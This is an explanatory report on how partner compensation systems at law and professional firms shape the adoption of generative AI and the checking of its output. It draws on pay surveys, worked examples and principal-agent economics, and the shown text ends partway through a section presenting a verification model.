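# How partners' pay affects whether professional firms check the work of AI

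## How partners are paid and what checking AI output involves

Most large law firms, and many accounting and consulting firms, are partnerships, which means their owners work in the firm and divide its profit each year. These firms now use generative AI to draft contracts, memos, audit papers and slide decks, and some of the output is plausible but wrong. Partners largely decide which tools to buy and how carefully to check the output, and their own income depends on how people at the firm spend their time.

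People disagree about how partners' pay affects whether they adopt AI and check its work. Some argue that partners who sell hours have little reason to adopt a tool that saves hours. Others argue that partners whose pay tracks their revenue will adopt the tool readily and skimp on the checking. A third view is that clients and courts already punish bad work enough to make checking worthwhile for partners. Hardly anyone has measured the link between partner pay and AI checking directly, so much of the argument is inferred from older research on pay and quality.

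### How a partnership makes its money

The basic unit of sale in law is the billable hour, an hour of work that the firm charges to a client at a set rate. Partners at large US law firms billed an average of 1,721 hours each, according to Major, Lindsey & Africa's *Law Firm Partner Compensation Increases by 26% Since 2022* (2024), a release on the legal recruiter's regular pay survey. Global Legal Post's *AmLaw 200 partner pay hits record $1.4m* reports an average rate of $1,114 an hour from the same survey. Multiplying the two gives roughly $1.9 million a year for a typical partner's own time, before discounts.

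The main alternative is a fixed fee, a price for the work that the firm and client agree on and that doesn't depend on the hours it takes. The firm keeps the saving if the work takes less time than planned and bears the cost if it takes more.

Partners also sell other people's time. Clients pay more for a junior's hours than the junior's salary and overheads cost, and the partners keep the difference. Leverage is the number of junior staff whose work each partner sells. In law, the usual measure is the number of lawyers outside the equity partnership for each equity partner, a part-owner who takes a share of profit. At Quinn Emanuel, a US litigation firm, that ratio rose from 4.4 in 2022 to 5.9 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Quinn Emanuel Partners Join Rare Club With $9 Million Payout*.

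Firms compare themselves by profit per equity partner, which is total profit divided by the number of equity partners. It equals profit margin times revenue per lawyer times the number of lawyers per equity partner. A firm can therefore raise the figure by earning more or by having fewer equity partners. The second option is one attraction of the "non-equity" tier that many firms have added, whose partners hold the title but don't share the profits. The average across the hundred highest-grossing US firms was about $2.995 million in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *A Successful Am Law 100 Compensation Model Means 'More Flexibility'* (2025), a reprint from *The American Lawyer*. Latham & Watkins reached $8.65 million in 2025 on revenue of $8.3 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Latham Generated Record $8.3 Billion in Global Revenue Last Year* (2026).

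### The same two partners under five pay systems

A hypothetical law firm has two equity partners, Hill and Marsh, and four salaried juniors. Each partner bills 1,600 hours at $550 and each junior 1,750 hours at $320, so revenue comes to $4 million. Salaries, rent, software and insurance cost $2.4 million. That leaves $1.6 million of profit, or $800,000 per equity partner.

Hill has been a partner for twenty years and Marsh for six. Hill runs matters that bring in $2.2 million of the fees, and Marsh runs those that bring in the other $1.8 million. But Marsh introduced clients worth $3 million a year, and Hill introduced clients worth $1 million.

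| How the firm divides the $1.6 million | Hill | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Lockstep (60 points to 40) | $960,000 | $640,000 |
| Fees from the matters each partner runs | $880,000 | $720,000 |
| Origination credit only | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Mixed (three quarters lockstep, one quarter origination) | $820,000 | $780,000 |

Under lockstep, a partner's share of profit rises with seniority and does not depend on personal revenue. Edge International's *2015 Global Partner Compensation System Survey* (2015) treats equal shares as a type of lockstep. The third and fourth rows both show revenue-based pay (lawyers call it "eat what you kill"), which depends mainly on the fees a partner brings in or collects. The amounts in these two rows differ widely because origination credit goes to the partner who won the client or matter, regardless of who does the work.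 Marsh earns almost twice as much under the fourth row as under lockstep, although the firm earns the same amount in both cases.

Lockstep encourages partners to put the firm first, but it comes under strain when a high earner feels undervalued or a colleague stops working hard. Revenue formulas are simple and most partners regard them as fair, though critics say they encourage partners to put their own short-term interests first. The Practice's *Defining the Perfect Partner* (2023), an article by the law-firm consultant Moray McLaren, describes a partner at a global firm who preferred to send foreign work to an outside local firm instead of the firm's own office abroad. The partner could take credit for the whole invoice only if the work went to the outside firm.

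Some firms combine the two systems. In "modified" lockstep the firm adds a bonus for high performers, and in "managed" lockstep partners must pass a review, say every three years, before they move up a step. A few firms set pay by judgement. Covington & Burling bases it on overall contribution and gives no origination credit, according to ABA Journal's *This BigLaw firm is one of few without origination credits*. One consultant objects that, without numbers, partners who talk up their successes may do better than quieter ones.

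Firms also differ in the size of the profit pool, the group of partners who share profits. Hill and Marsh are a pool of two. In other firms the pool may be an office, a practice or several hundred partners worldwide. The larger the pool, the less a shared cost or loss affects any one partner.

### Which systems firms actually use

Pure lockstep has nearly vanished from large US firms. *2020 Partner Compensation Survey* (Lowe, 2020), an earlier edition of the recruiter's survey, found that 84% of partners worked at firms with no lockstep and 15% at firms that were generally lockstep with some variance. Only 1% of partners, or 14 people, described their firm as pure lockstep. According to Law.com reporting cited in *Biglaw's Lockstep Partner Compensation Is Dying* (Rubino, 2026), only one Wall Street firm still appeared to use pure lockstep by June 2026, and even that firm was widening the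 gap between its best-paid and worst-paid partners.

London firms have moved in the same direction. Freshfields, one of the City's old elite firms, used to award partners points for tenure, each worth about £70,000 in 2025. Most partners held 40 points, worth about £2.8 million in total. The firm switched to performance-based pay late that year and has since cut some partners' points, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Freshfields cuts partners, equity shares in US growth push* (So, 2026).

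The usual reason is that firms compete to hire each other's partners. Simons argues in *How a Law Firm's Comp System Affects Profitability and Partner Satisfaction* that lockstep's main weakness is long-running gaps between what partners contribute and what they earn, which let rivals hire away the most productive. Firms have responded by widening the gap between their highest-paid and lowest-paid partners. Bonus pools historically took 5 to 8% of net income and now often take 10 to 12% or more, according to the article that Mayer Brown reprinted. In the top hundred US firms, the best-paid partner earned on average about 12 times as much as the worst-paid in 2025, according to ABA Journal's *More top partners are earning over $40M, including bonuses*.

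The differences between pay systems are somewhat smaller than their labels suggest. In an International Bar Association survey of more than 100 firms worldwide, described in The Practice, 57% of the firms that called themselves "eat what you kill" said they also reward non-financial contributions. McLaren still thinks money is the main driver of rewards, regardless of what is on the scorecards.

Origination credit, by contrast, is very common in big US firms. In a survey reported in January 2019 and reprinted by Mintz, a Boston law firm, as *Law Firms Are Reimagining Origination Credit*, 39 of 47 responding firms tracked it. Of those 39, 14 had no formal rules for awarding the credit, and only eight let it expire after a set time. Mintz caps any one partner's credit for a client at 75%. In the same article, two consultants from one firm connect origination credit to quality. Janet Stanton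 says partners often hoard a client to keep the credit, which may mean doing work they are not the best qualified to do. Bruce MacEwen adds that partners who practise outside their core expertise are a major source of malpractice claims, though he is repeating what a malpractice lawyer told him. Together, their remarks describe one way pay could affect the quality of work.

Major, Lindsey & Africa's 2024 law-firm survey put average partner pay at $1.4 million, up 26% in two years. Equity partners averaged $1.9 million and non-equity partners $558,000. The median was $800,000, according to ABA Journal's *Average BigLaw partner compensation increased 26% in 2 years*, so a few very high earners pull the average up. The recruiter attributes the rise mainly to originations (the business partners bring in), which also grew by 26%, and to a lesser extent to higher billing rates. Hours were only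 2% above their 2014 level, while pay had nearly doubled. On these figures, partners earn more by winning clients and charging more, and hardly at all by working longer.

The sample calls for some caution. It consists of 1,718 partners at the 200 highest-grossing US firms, who reported their own pay for 2023. FindLaw reports 53,587 invitations, so the response rate was about 3%.

For consulting, the executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles published its *2026 US Professional Services Partner Compensation Survey* (2026) in July. Management and advisory consultants were the largest group of respondents, and about 70% of respondents worked at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue. Of the partners surveyed, 44% had revenue targets above $10 million. Half used AI frequently in client work, and 27% of those frequent users thought it had improved delivery to a large extent, compared with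 5% of occasional users. The survey is small compared with the legal one; the previous edition, the *2024 US Professional Services Partner Compensation Survey* (2024), drew on 187 partners.

Neither set of figures links a partner's pay to how that partner checks AI output. The closest evidence is Simons's comparison of 4,266 responses from US equity partners between 2012 and 2018. Partners who could not see each other's pay billed the same hours as partners at firms with open pay, but they brought in 19% less work and had 1.9 juniors each instead of 2.9. Simons suspects that secrecy dampens competition. That is plausible, but cautious lawyers may also prefer firms that keep pay secret. The comparison covers how much partners sell and delegate, and does not measure how carefully they work.

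### One memo, from AI tool to client

A manufacturer asks Hill and Marsh whether it can end a supply contract early. Marsh takes the matter and asks a junior to write the first draft. The junior uploads the contract to an AI tool and gets back a ten-page memo. The memo cites a court decision that does not exist, and it does not mention a clause, deep in a schedule, that requires ninety days' notice.

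Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on the work of another (the agent) and cannot fully observe it. Here the client depends on the firm in this way, the firm on the partner, the partner on the junior, and the junior on the AI tool.

An AI tool bears no loss when its output is wrong. Some products link each citation to its source, which makes an invented case easy to catch, but nothing on the page shows that a clause is missing. The vendor might lose a customer over such an omission, but its contract will usually cap what it owes.

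The junior, who has the contract and access to a legal database, is in the best position to find both faults. Looking up the citations might take half an hour, and reading the contract properly another two hours. At $320 an hour, this checking costs $800. The client pays under hourly billing, if Marsh bills the time and the client does not object, but the firm pays under a fixed fee. The junior earns the same salary either way, and mostly stands to lose reputation or, at worst, the job.

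Marsh sees a polished memo, but has to ask what instructions the junior typed and which checks the junior ran or skipped. An experienced reader may notice an unfamiliar case name, but has to go back to the contract to find the notice clause. Marsh also has a professional duty to supervise.

The pay system affects how much of the cost of checking falls on the partner who does it. Suppose Marsh spends ten unbillable hours rechecking this and similar drafts and could otherwise have sold that time. The firm loses $5,500 in fees. Under lockstep, $2,200 of that comes out of Marsh's pay and $3,300 out of Hill's. If pay instead follows the fees from the matters each partner runs, Marsh loses about $3,700, because Marsh's share of the profit also shrinks.

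The firm as an institution has the least information about any single memo. It pays for the software, the training and the insurance, and when a client sues, it pays whatever the insurer does not. If the uninsured part comes to $100,000, Hill loses $60,000 under lockstep over a memo Hill never saw. A firm with a clawback, which lets it take back pay already awarded if the work later proves defective, could shift more of the loss to Marsh.

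The client sees the finished memo and the invoice. It hired lawyers because it could not answer the question itself, so it is poorly placed to judge their answer. A company with its own legal department can check the memo, but at its own expense. The client may never notice the invented case. It will find out about the notice clause when the supplier sues, and it will bear that loss before any attempt to recover the money from the firm.

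### Checking a document and overseeing a firm

Verification means checking an AI output against sources, or by independent work, before anyone relies on it. Examples include looking up a cited decision and reading a contract afresh. Reading a memo to see whether it sounds right is not verification, nor is asking the same tool to confirm its answer.

Oversight practices include verification, supervision, tool approval, record-keeping and error monitoring across the firm. Verification might catch the notice clause the tool missed in the manufacturer's memo, but a single careful reader can't tell whether the tool misses such clauses in fifty other memos. The firm needs broader oversight to find that out.

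Checking a single memo reveals very little about how often an AI tool makes mistakes. Suppose 2% of a tool's citations are false and a memo contains twenty. If the errors are independent, the chance that a memo contains at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A junior who checks one memo thoroughly will therefore find nothing wrong about two times in three, and may well check the next one less thoroughly. A firm that logged the results of 300 such checks would see about 100 memos with a false citation, and would know it had a problem.

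The two kinds of work are also paid for differently. An hour of verification belongs to a particular matter, so the firm can try to bill the client for it. Testing software and keeping an error log are overhead that the firm can't bill to a client and must fund from the profit pool. A partner who does this work gets no billable hours or origination credit for it unless the firm decides to count it.

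A meticulous partner may verify all AI output at a firm with no AI policy, while partners at another firm may ignore a long policy when they are under deadline. A survey that asks firms whether they have an AI policy therefore measures formal oversight and doesn't show whether anyone checked the AI's work.

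## The view that billing by the hour keeps AI out

Many people who run or advise law firms think hourly billing is a major reason firms have been slow to change how they work with AI. A firm that sells time earns less when a tool saves time, and so do partners whose pay depends on hours or on collections (the fees clients pay). On this view, those partners will resist tools that replace billable work but welcome tools that save them time on work they can't bill.

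In *Show Me the Incentives*, Harrington argues that most lawyers who hold back from AI are responding sensibly to the risks and rewards they face. If a firm makes most of its money from billing by the hour, "a technology that reduces hours creates tension". An article by the Silicon Valley law firm Cooley (2026) argues that pricing by the billable hour measures input, while clients care about outcomes.

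Others blame the pay formula in particular. Catherine Alman MacDonagh, who runs the Legal Lean Sigma Institute, told the Association of Legal Administrators that most ways of evaluating and rewarding lawyers show "an alarming commitment to inefficiency". In Legal Futures' *AI and private equity "reshaping partner pay"*, Zulon Begum, a partner at the London firm CM Murray, warned of "a real risk of misalignment" at firms that buy AI to save time but still base pay on billable hours. Brown, MacEwen and Stanton (2024) say in *Exploring the Impact of AI on the Economics of BigLaw* that most firms primarily reward billed hours and will have to stop doing so as hours matter less.

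That last claim probably overstates the importance of a partner's own hours, since partner pay nearly doubled over a decade in which hours rose by 2%. But partners paid for bringing in clients can lose income too, because collections from those clients fall when the team bills less time. These views come from practitioners, some of whom sell advice on how firms should change. None of them compares AI use at firms with different pay systems, though the arithmetic behind their view is easier to check.

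### What a partner loses when AI saves time

Suppose a matter takes 100 hours of work by associates (salaried junior lawyers) at $600 an hour. The client pays $60,000, and the partner who runs the matter gets 20% of that, or $12,000. If an AI tool cuts the work to 40 hours, the fee falls to $24,000 and the partner's share to $4,800, so the partner earns $7,200 less for the same matter.

A 60% saving is large for a whole matter. *The AI-Conomics of Legal Services* (2025), a study by a German law school's research centre (the Bucerius Center on the Legal Profession) and the pricing consultancy Simon-Kucher, estimates average savings of 10 to 30%. At 20%, the partner's share would fall from $12,000 to $9,600. Savings on some tasks are much larger. At one large US firm, a system for responding to complaints in high-volume litigation cut associate time from 16 hours to three or four minutes, according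 to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. At $600 an hour, the charge for that time would fall from $9,600 to no more than $40.

For the firm as a whole, profit falls faster than revenue. Suppose AI cuts partners' hours by 5% and juniors' hours by 20% at Hill and Marsh's firm. Revenue drops by $536,000, or 13%. If the firm keeps all four juniors and its costs stay at $2.4 million, profit drops by the same $536,000, or a third. Brown and colleagues cite a model with the same two assumptions, in which revenue falls by 13% and profit margins by 7%. Bucerius Center on the Legal Profession and Simon-Kucher also use those assumptions and find that revenue falls by 16% and profit by 28%, not counting the cost of the AI.

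No pay formula can remove that loss, because it only decides how Hill and Marsh split it. The formula has more effect when a partner is deciding whether to use the tool on a single matter. In a lockstep firm with 100 equal partners and fixed costs, losing $36,000 in fees costs the partner on the matter $360, compared with $7,200 for a partner who gets 20% of collections. So a lockstep partner in a large profit pool has little personal reason to avoid the tool, although all the partners' incomes will fall noticeably if everyone uses it. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it assumes that nobody at the lockstep firm watches partners' billings.

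### Raising the rate or finding more work

The partner can get back to $12,000 by charging $1,500 an hour for the 40 hours, by finding 60 more hours of work at $600, or by combining the two, such as billing 60 hours at $1,000. In general, if AI removes a share *s* of the hours, the hourly rate has to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep the fee the same, which is 2.5 for a 60% saving and 1.25 for a 20% saving.

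An hourly rate of $1,500 would be steep for an associate. Standard rates at the hundred highest-grossing US firms passed $1,000 for the first time in 2025, though some lawyers charged $2,000, according to Thomson Reuters. Smaller increases look achievable. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) note in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that the largest US firms reported 13% revenue growth in 2025 on nearly flat hours. A 13% rise in revenue per hour would make up for an 11.5% cut in hours.

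Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, also model how expensive firms could keep raising prices. As AI improves their cheaper rivals, the most price-sensitive work moves to them. The clients who remain care less about price, so the expensive firm can charge a higher markup on less work. That would protect only the partners whose clients stayed.

Clients may also refuse to pay more. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have been asking their outside lawyers for a share of the savings, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026).

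Whether there are 60 extra hours of work to do depends on how much more legal work clients would buy if each matter cost less. Brown and colleagues think clients would buy very little more, because a company facing a lawsuit has to defend itself at almost any price. If so, a firm can fill its spare hours only by taking work from other firms, and firms can't all do that.

Managers at large firms are more hopeful. In interviews by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession at ten of the hundred highest-grossing US firms, the dominant view was that total hours would stay level or grow as lawyers spent more time on analysis and strategy. The interviewees were chief operating officers and partners responsible for deploying AI, so they may be more optimistic than their colleagues. Baker McKenzie, which has begun to charge some clients by value, also expects to use the time it saves to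 increase "the speed and volume" of its work, according to *WSJ* (Speck 2026), a blog post about a *Wall Street Journal* story.

Even if the work exists, another partner may get credit for the 60 new hours. The firm then recovers its $60,000, but the first partner still receives $4,800.

### Time that partners never bill

Lawyers already do a lot of work they don't charge for. They "write down" a bill by removing time from it, often because a task took longer than they think the client should pay for. The average partner writes down 300 hours of their own work a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *The AI-driven future of legal efficiency* (2025). In the underlying survey of 315 lawyers, partners reported losing about 71 hours a year to learning unfamiliar areas of law and 67 to correcting associates' work.

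Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, says that fear of losing billable hours is a common objection to AI, though its evidence is anecdotal. It advises using AI for unbilled work.

The example shows why that advice might appeal to partners. Suppose the client will pay for only 80 of the 100 hours, so the fee is $48,000 and the partner gets $9,600. A tool that removes just the 20 unpaid hours leaves both figures unchanged and frees an associate for other work. A better tool that cuts the whole job to 40 hours halves both figures, so a partner with no other work to sell would prefer the first tool.

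So the view, properly stated, predicts that firms will use AI selectively rather than refuse it. That fits with interviews that the Bucerius Center on the Legal Profession and Simon-Kucher held with 15 managing partners. Of these, 60% expected AI to raise their profits, partly because it would reduce tedious work that they can't fully charge for.

But some of this unbilled work, which partners would most like to reduce, is review in which they catch mistakes. Thomson Reuters suggests that firms run associates' drafts through AI before a partner sees them, and expects this to cut partners' review time by 25 to 40%.

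### The same matter for a fixed fee

Now suppose the firm agrees to do the matter for a fixed $60,000, and each associate hour costs the firm $200. Without AI, the work costs $20,000 and the firm makes $40,000. With AI, the work costs $8,000 and the firm makes $52,000. But a partner who gets 20% of collections receives $12,000 either way, so gains nothing from learning the tool.

A different pay formula would change that. The table adds a partner who gets 30% of the profit on the matter and whose share without AI is also $12,000.

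| | Fee | Firm's profit | Partner's pay at 20% of collections | Partner's pay at 30% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either type of fee, no AI | $60,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Hourly billing, with AI | $24,000 | $16,000 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Fixed fee, with AI | $60,000 | $52,000 | $12,000 | $15,600 |

The type of fee and the pay formula are therefore separate causes. Under hourly billing, the partner loses $7,200 with either formula. A fixed fee removes the loss, but the partner gains only if pay also depends on profit. *The Compensation Opportunity*, a newsletter article by ehrdz, makes a similar point about firms that pay a partner who delivers fixed-fee work profitably the same as one who bills by the hour and writes off 20%. Such a firm may want to move to fixed fees, but its pay system discourages the change.

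Paying partners on profit is harder than paying them on collections. Collections appear on a bank statement, but the firm has to allocate salaries and overheads to a matter to work out its profit. Brown and colleagues say very few law firms have the means or the will to measure profitability well.

The firm also may not get, or keep, the extra $12,000 of profit shown in the table. Associates draw the same salary however long the work takes, so the firm gains only if it puts them on other paying work or employs fewer of them. The fixed fee may not last either, because, as the Bucerius Center on the Legal Profession and Simon-Kucher point out, firms often set fixed fees by estimating the hours. If the firm bases its next quote on 40 hours at $600, the fee is back to $24,000.

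### Partners who retire before a tool pays off

A second argument, which would apply even if every client paid a fixed fee, is that partners close to retirement can lose money by investing in AI. Partners pay for new systems out of this year's profit, and they share in later profits only while they remain partners. Suppose each partner gives up $50,000 this year for a custom AI system that then adds $15,000 a year to each partner's income. Someone who retires after three years of higher income is $5,000 worse off, while someone who stays for ten is $100,000 better off. A shareholder who left early could sell the shares at a price that reflected the future gains, but a retiring partner usually has nothing comparable to sell.

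Lockstep may make this worse. Hill gets 60% of the profit at the two-partner firm, so Hill would bear 60% of the cost and probably have fewer years to benefit.

David, who writes the newsletter *Equity Partner*, applies the argument to AI. A partner close to retirement may see little personal return, while a younger one may favour the investment but have little influence over the vote. A mid-career partner who takes regular calls from recruiters may also leave before the system pays off. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, says senior partners inevitably take a "short term" view of expensive decisions.

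The idea that law firms underinvest is older than generative AI. Ribstein (2010), in *The Death of Big Law*, argues that they do so largely because they can't own what they develop. Rivals can copy a new contract clause, and lawyers who leave take their expertise with them. For example, law firms kept using a standard clause in government bonds after a Brussels court read it in an unprecedented way in 2000, and Ribstein suggests that they had little incentive to pay for research into better wording. Two lawyers, Lee Buchheit of Cleary Gottlieb and Philip Wood of Allen & Overy, did study the problem in depth. Cleary, a lockstep firm, paid Buchheit even though he spent much of his time on unbilled work, and it benefited when he took the lead in litigation over the clause. So lockstep can also support long-term work, because it rewards partners for building up the firm.

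Unlike expertise, AI software stays with the firm when a lawyer leaves. Hoffman (2026), in *AI is the business-model shock law firms need*, also offers the simpler explanation that law firms invested little in the past because they had little to invest in. Now that they have AI to invest in, some are spending heavily. Hoffman cites Kirkland & Ellis's plan to spend $500 million on it. A&O Shearman has committed $1.1 billion, but mostly in lawyers' time, according to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026). These commitments count against any claim that partnerships can't invest for the long term.

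The argument is weakest for ordinary software subscriptions. ehrdz expects AI spending of nearly $3,000 per lawyer in 2026, less than half what the partner in the example loses on one matter. At that price, a partner about to retire has more reason to worry about lost fees than about the cost of the tool.

### Who defends the existing measures

Robert Millard, a law-firm consultant who spoke at the same event as Begum, said that firms know they have to adopt AI but still measure people largely by billable hours. According to Legal Futures, he said "that status quo is protected by the most senior, most valuable, partners".

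Partners have the means to do this. Brown and colleagues point out that most law-firm leaders hold the job part-time and serve at the discretion of the other partners, who tend to resist changes that don't benefit them personally. An article from the accounting firm Baker Tilly goes further, claiming that a proposal will almost always fail if some equity partners see more than a nominal risk to revenue or short-term profit. That is too strong, given what Kirkland and A&O Shearman have committed. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession study gives a less political reason why firms still bill by the hour. They also use hours to manage performance and set pay, so they can't drop hourly billing without replacing much else.

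The most valuable partners may not have the most to lose. Brown and colleagues expect firms to invest in AI despite the lost billable hours, because clients will demand it and rivals will use it to win work. Firms would then compete harder for partners who bring in clients, and would pay them more, while partners who depend on other people's clients would struggle. If that is right, the partners with the most power to block AI could gain the most from it in the long run. Until then, they would still lose fees on every hourly matter that AI shortens.

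## The view that revenue-based pay leaves AI output unchecked

A fixed fee can give partners who are paid a share of profit a reason to use AI that hourly billing doesn't, but also a reason not to check its output. In the earlier example, a partner who gets 30% of the profit on a $60,000 matter earns $3,600 more once AI shortens the work. If associates then spend 15 hours checking the output, at a cost to the firm of $200 an hour, the partner's pay falls by $900.

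The second view is that firms will adopt AI readily but spend too little on checking its output, because partners' pay depends on the current year's fees or profit and hardly at all on how carefully anyone checked the work. This view rests on two economic arguments, from 1982 and 1991, and a 2026 model of workers who use AI. All three are theoretical, and none includes data on partners' pay.

### Paying for one task when the job has two

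In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay for a job when it can measure only part of the work. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a worker divides time between tasks, and each extra hour on one task makes it harder to spend time on the others. The worker shifts time towards whichever task pays more for the next hour. If the worker earns a bonus for the measured task and nothing for the unmeasured one, and the two compete for the same hours, the worker drops the unmeasured task altogether.

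It can therefore be best to pay no bonus, even for something the employer can measure well. Holmström and Milgrom show this with a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder neglect the details. With flat pay, builders earn the same however they divide their hours, so they are willing to divide them as the owner wants. The proof assumes that work is not unpleasant up to some limit, so people will do some work without a bonus.

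Firms can measure the fees a partner collects, but they can hardly measure verification, because only some failures come to light, such as the invented citations that have turned up in court filings. On this view, partners with revenue-based pay will therefore put their time, and their juniors' time, into work that brings in fees.

The prediction applies mainly when the firm charges a fixed fee or the client refuses to pay for the hours spent checking, since a partner can earn more from checking if the firm bills for it.

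The view also depends on checking and bringing in revenue competing for a partner's time. Holmström and Milgrom find that if doing one task makes the other easier, the employer should pay a larger bonus for the measured task. Reading a client's contract closely could bring in revenue because the partner may notice other work to sell, but looking up twenty citations probably won't.

Professional pride and the duty to supervise also give partners reasons to check AI output. Most lawyers presumably care whether their advice is right, so revenue-based pay is more likely to reduce checking than to end it.

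In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes two ways to get more of a task that is hard to measure. The employer can pay for it directly, using whatever poor measure exists, or cut the bonus on the competing task. Lockstep pay takes the second approach, since a lockstep partner loses little by spending an hour on work that earns no fees. The 1991 paper also suggests splitting the job, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest. A law firm could do this by assigning verification to salaried reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on fees.

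The lecture illustrates the argument with two corporate scandals. Wells Fargo, a US bank, measured its branch managers' performance daily and rewarded them for selling more products to each customer. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge, which earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. Holmström thinks pressure on BP's exploration division to be more aggressive was probably one cause of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. He points out that a short delay in repairing a backup system can seem to carry little risk. Skipping one check on one memo can seem equally harmless. But he chose both cases because they fit the theory, so they don't show how often strong incentives lead to neglect.

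### Who pays for a check and who gains from it

The older argument concerns people who share what they produce. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) studied free-riding, or doing too little because others get most of the benefit. He concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the people who work in them.

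*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of teaching notes, goes through the proof. The members of a team can see their total output but not each other's effort, and they divide all the output among themselves. The team as a whole does best if each member works until the output from one more hour is worth only as much as the effort it takes. Members will do this only if they each keep everything their extra hour produces. But their shares of an extra dollar must add up to one dollar, so they can't each keep all of it. Two equal partners keep 50 cents each, and 50 equal partners keep two cents each.

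That version of the proof covers only rules under which pay rises smoothly with output. A team might instead cut pay sharply when output misses a target. Since nobody knows who slacked, the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them, and the cuts add up to more than the lost output. A team that always shares out everything can't impose such cuts, but it could if an outsider kept the withheld pay. Each member would then get a set amount when output reached the target and nothing when it fell short.

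The arithmetic for AI checking is similar. Suppose a firm with 50 partners does a matter for a fixed fee, and the partner in charge gets 20% of the profit on it. Checking the AI's output properly costs the firm $3,000 and removes a 1% chance of an uninsured $500,000 loss, an expected loss of $5,000. The firm should order the check because its expected net gain is $2,000.

For the partner in charge, the check reduces pay by $600 (20% of $3,000), but if all 50 partners share losses equally, that partner's share of the expected saving is only $100. The table compares this with two other ways of dividing the same costs and losses. It omits the partner's small share of whatever profit goes to the pool.

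| How the firm divides costs and losses | Cost of the check to the partner | Loss the partner avoids | Partner's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner bears 20% of the cost, and all 50 share the loss | $600 | $100 | −$500 |
| All 50 share both equally | $60 | $100 | +$40 |
| Partner bears 20% of both | $600 | $1,000 | +$400 |

The problem in the first row arises because the partner bears 20% of the cost of checking but only 2% of the loss from not checking. The partner would therefore order this $3,000 check only if it averted an expected loss of more than $30,000. Either equal sharing or charging losses to the matter that caused them would make the two percentages equal.

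Equal sharing works here only because the firm pays for the check. If the partner instead gives up a free evening they value at $600 to do it, they bear that whole loss but still gain only $100. This is the problem in Holmström's argument, and lockstep does not solve it.

Because the fee is fixed, the check doesn't reduce the pay of a partner who gets 20% of collections, with no deduction for costs, if the associates have time to spare. If they are busy, the 15 hours of checking might come out of other work for the same partner at $600 an hour. The partner then loses $9,000 in collections, and therefore $1,800 in pay. So pay based purely on fees discourages checking most when the team is busy, which may also be when people make more mistakes.

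The number of partners sharing the profits also matters. In a firm with eight partners, each partner's share of the $5,000 would be $625, and the partner in charge would only just choose to order the check. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, similarly concluded that when an employer sees only a team's joint output, incentive contracts can be more efficient for small teams than for large ones. They found this consistent with US survey data on workers, though not specifically on partners.

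Later work complicates the case against partnerships. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes get efficient effort from them while sharing out all its output. The rule that achieves this in the widest range of cases is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one when output is low, though partners seem unlikely to vote for it. *Profit Sharing and Incentives* (Ozdenoren and Rubanov, 2022) presents a model suggesting that law and consulting firms are often partnerships precisely because effort there is hard to observe. Real partners can also see some of each other's work, and can push out a colleague whose carelessness becomes known.

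The firm's reputation connects the two classic arguments. Holmström and Milgrom argue that strong pay for output suits independent contractors, who own the assets they work with and so have a reason to look after them, and that employees, who don't own those assets, should have weaker pay for output. A sole practitioner with revenue-based pay is like the contractor, because bad work damages the practitioner's own reputation. One of 50 equal partners has the contractor's strong incentive to produce but owns only 2% of the firm's reputation. The problem is probably smaller where clients are loyal to a particular partner, because that partner has much more than 2% to lose.

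### A model of using AI and checking its work

Neither classic argument includes AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI tool and then decide how carefully to check the result.

The worker chooses whether to do the task by hand or delegate it to the AI, and how much effort to put into checking the AI's output, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. A delegated task can therefore succeed either because the AI got it right or because the worker caught and fixed its mistake.

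Workers differ in execution efficiency, which determines how hard it is for them to do the task by hand, and in verification reliability, which determines how many AI errors they catch with a given amount of effort. They always catch more errors with more effort, but with diminishing returns.

The worker and the institution judge the outcome differently. The worker's utility is the benefit from success times the chance of success, minus the loss from failure times the chance of failure, minus the effort the work takes. The institution's utility has the same form, but the institution gains more from success, loses more from failure and subtracts only part of the worker's effort. The worker picks the option that maximizes the worker's own utility, and that choice also determines the institution's utility.

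The worker decides how carefully to check by maximising what the paper calls the verification surplus. In simplified notation, it is:

(1 − *a*) × (*Sw* − *C*) × *D* − *V*

Here *a* is the chance that the AI gets the task right, and *w* is the chance that the worker does. *S* is the worker's stake, the benefit from success plus the loss from failure. *C* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *D* is the chance that the check catches an error, and *V* is the cost of the check. The formula multiplies the chance of an error by the chance of finding it and the value of fixing it, then subtracts the cost of the check.

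In the paper's default case, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The stakes are 14 for the worker and 26 for the institution, which counts 30% of the worker's costs. Full checking costs the worker 1. The results below were calculated for this report from those defaults, with execution efficiency set at 0.5, so doing the task by hand costs 2.5.

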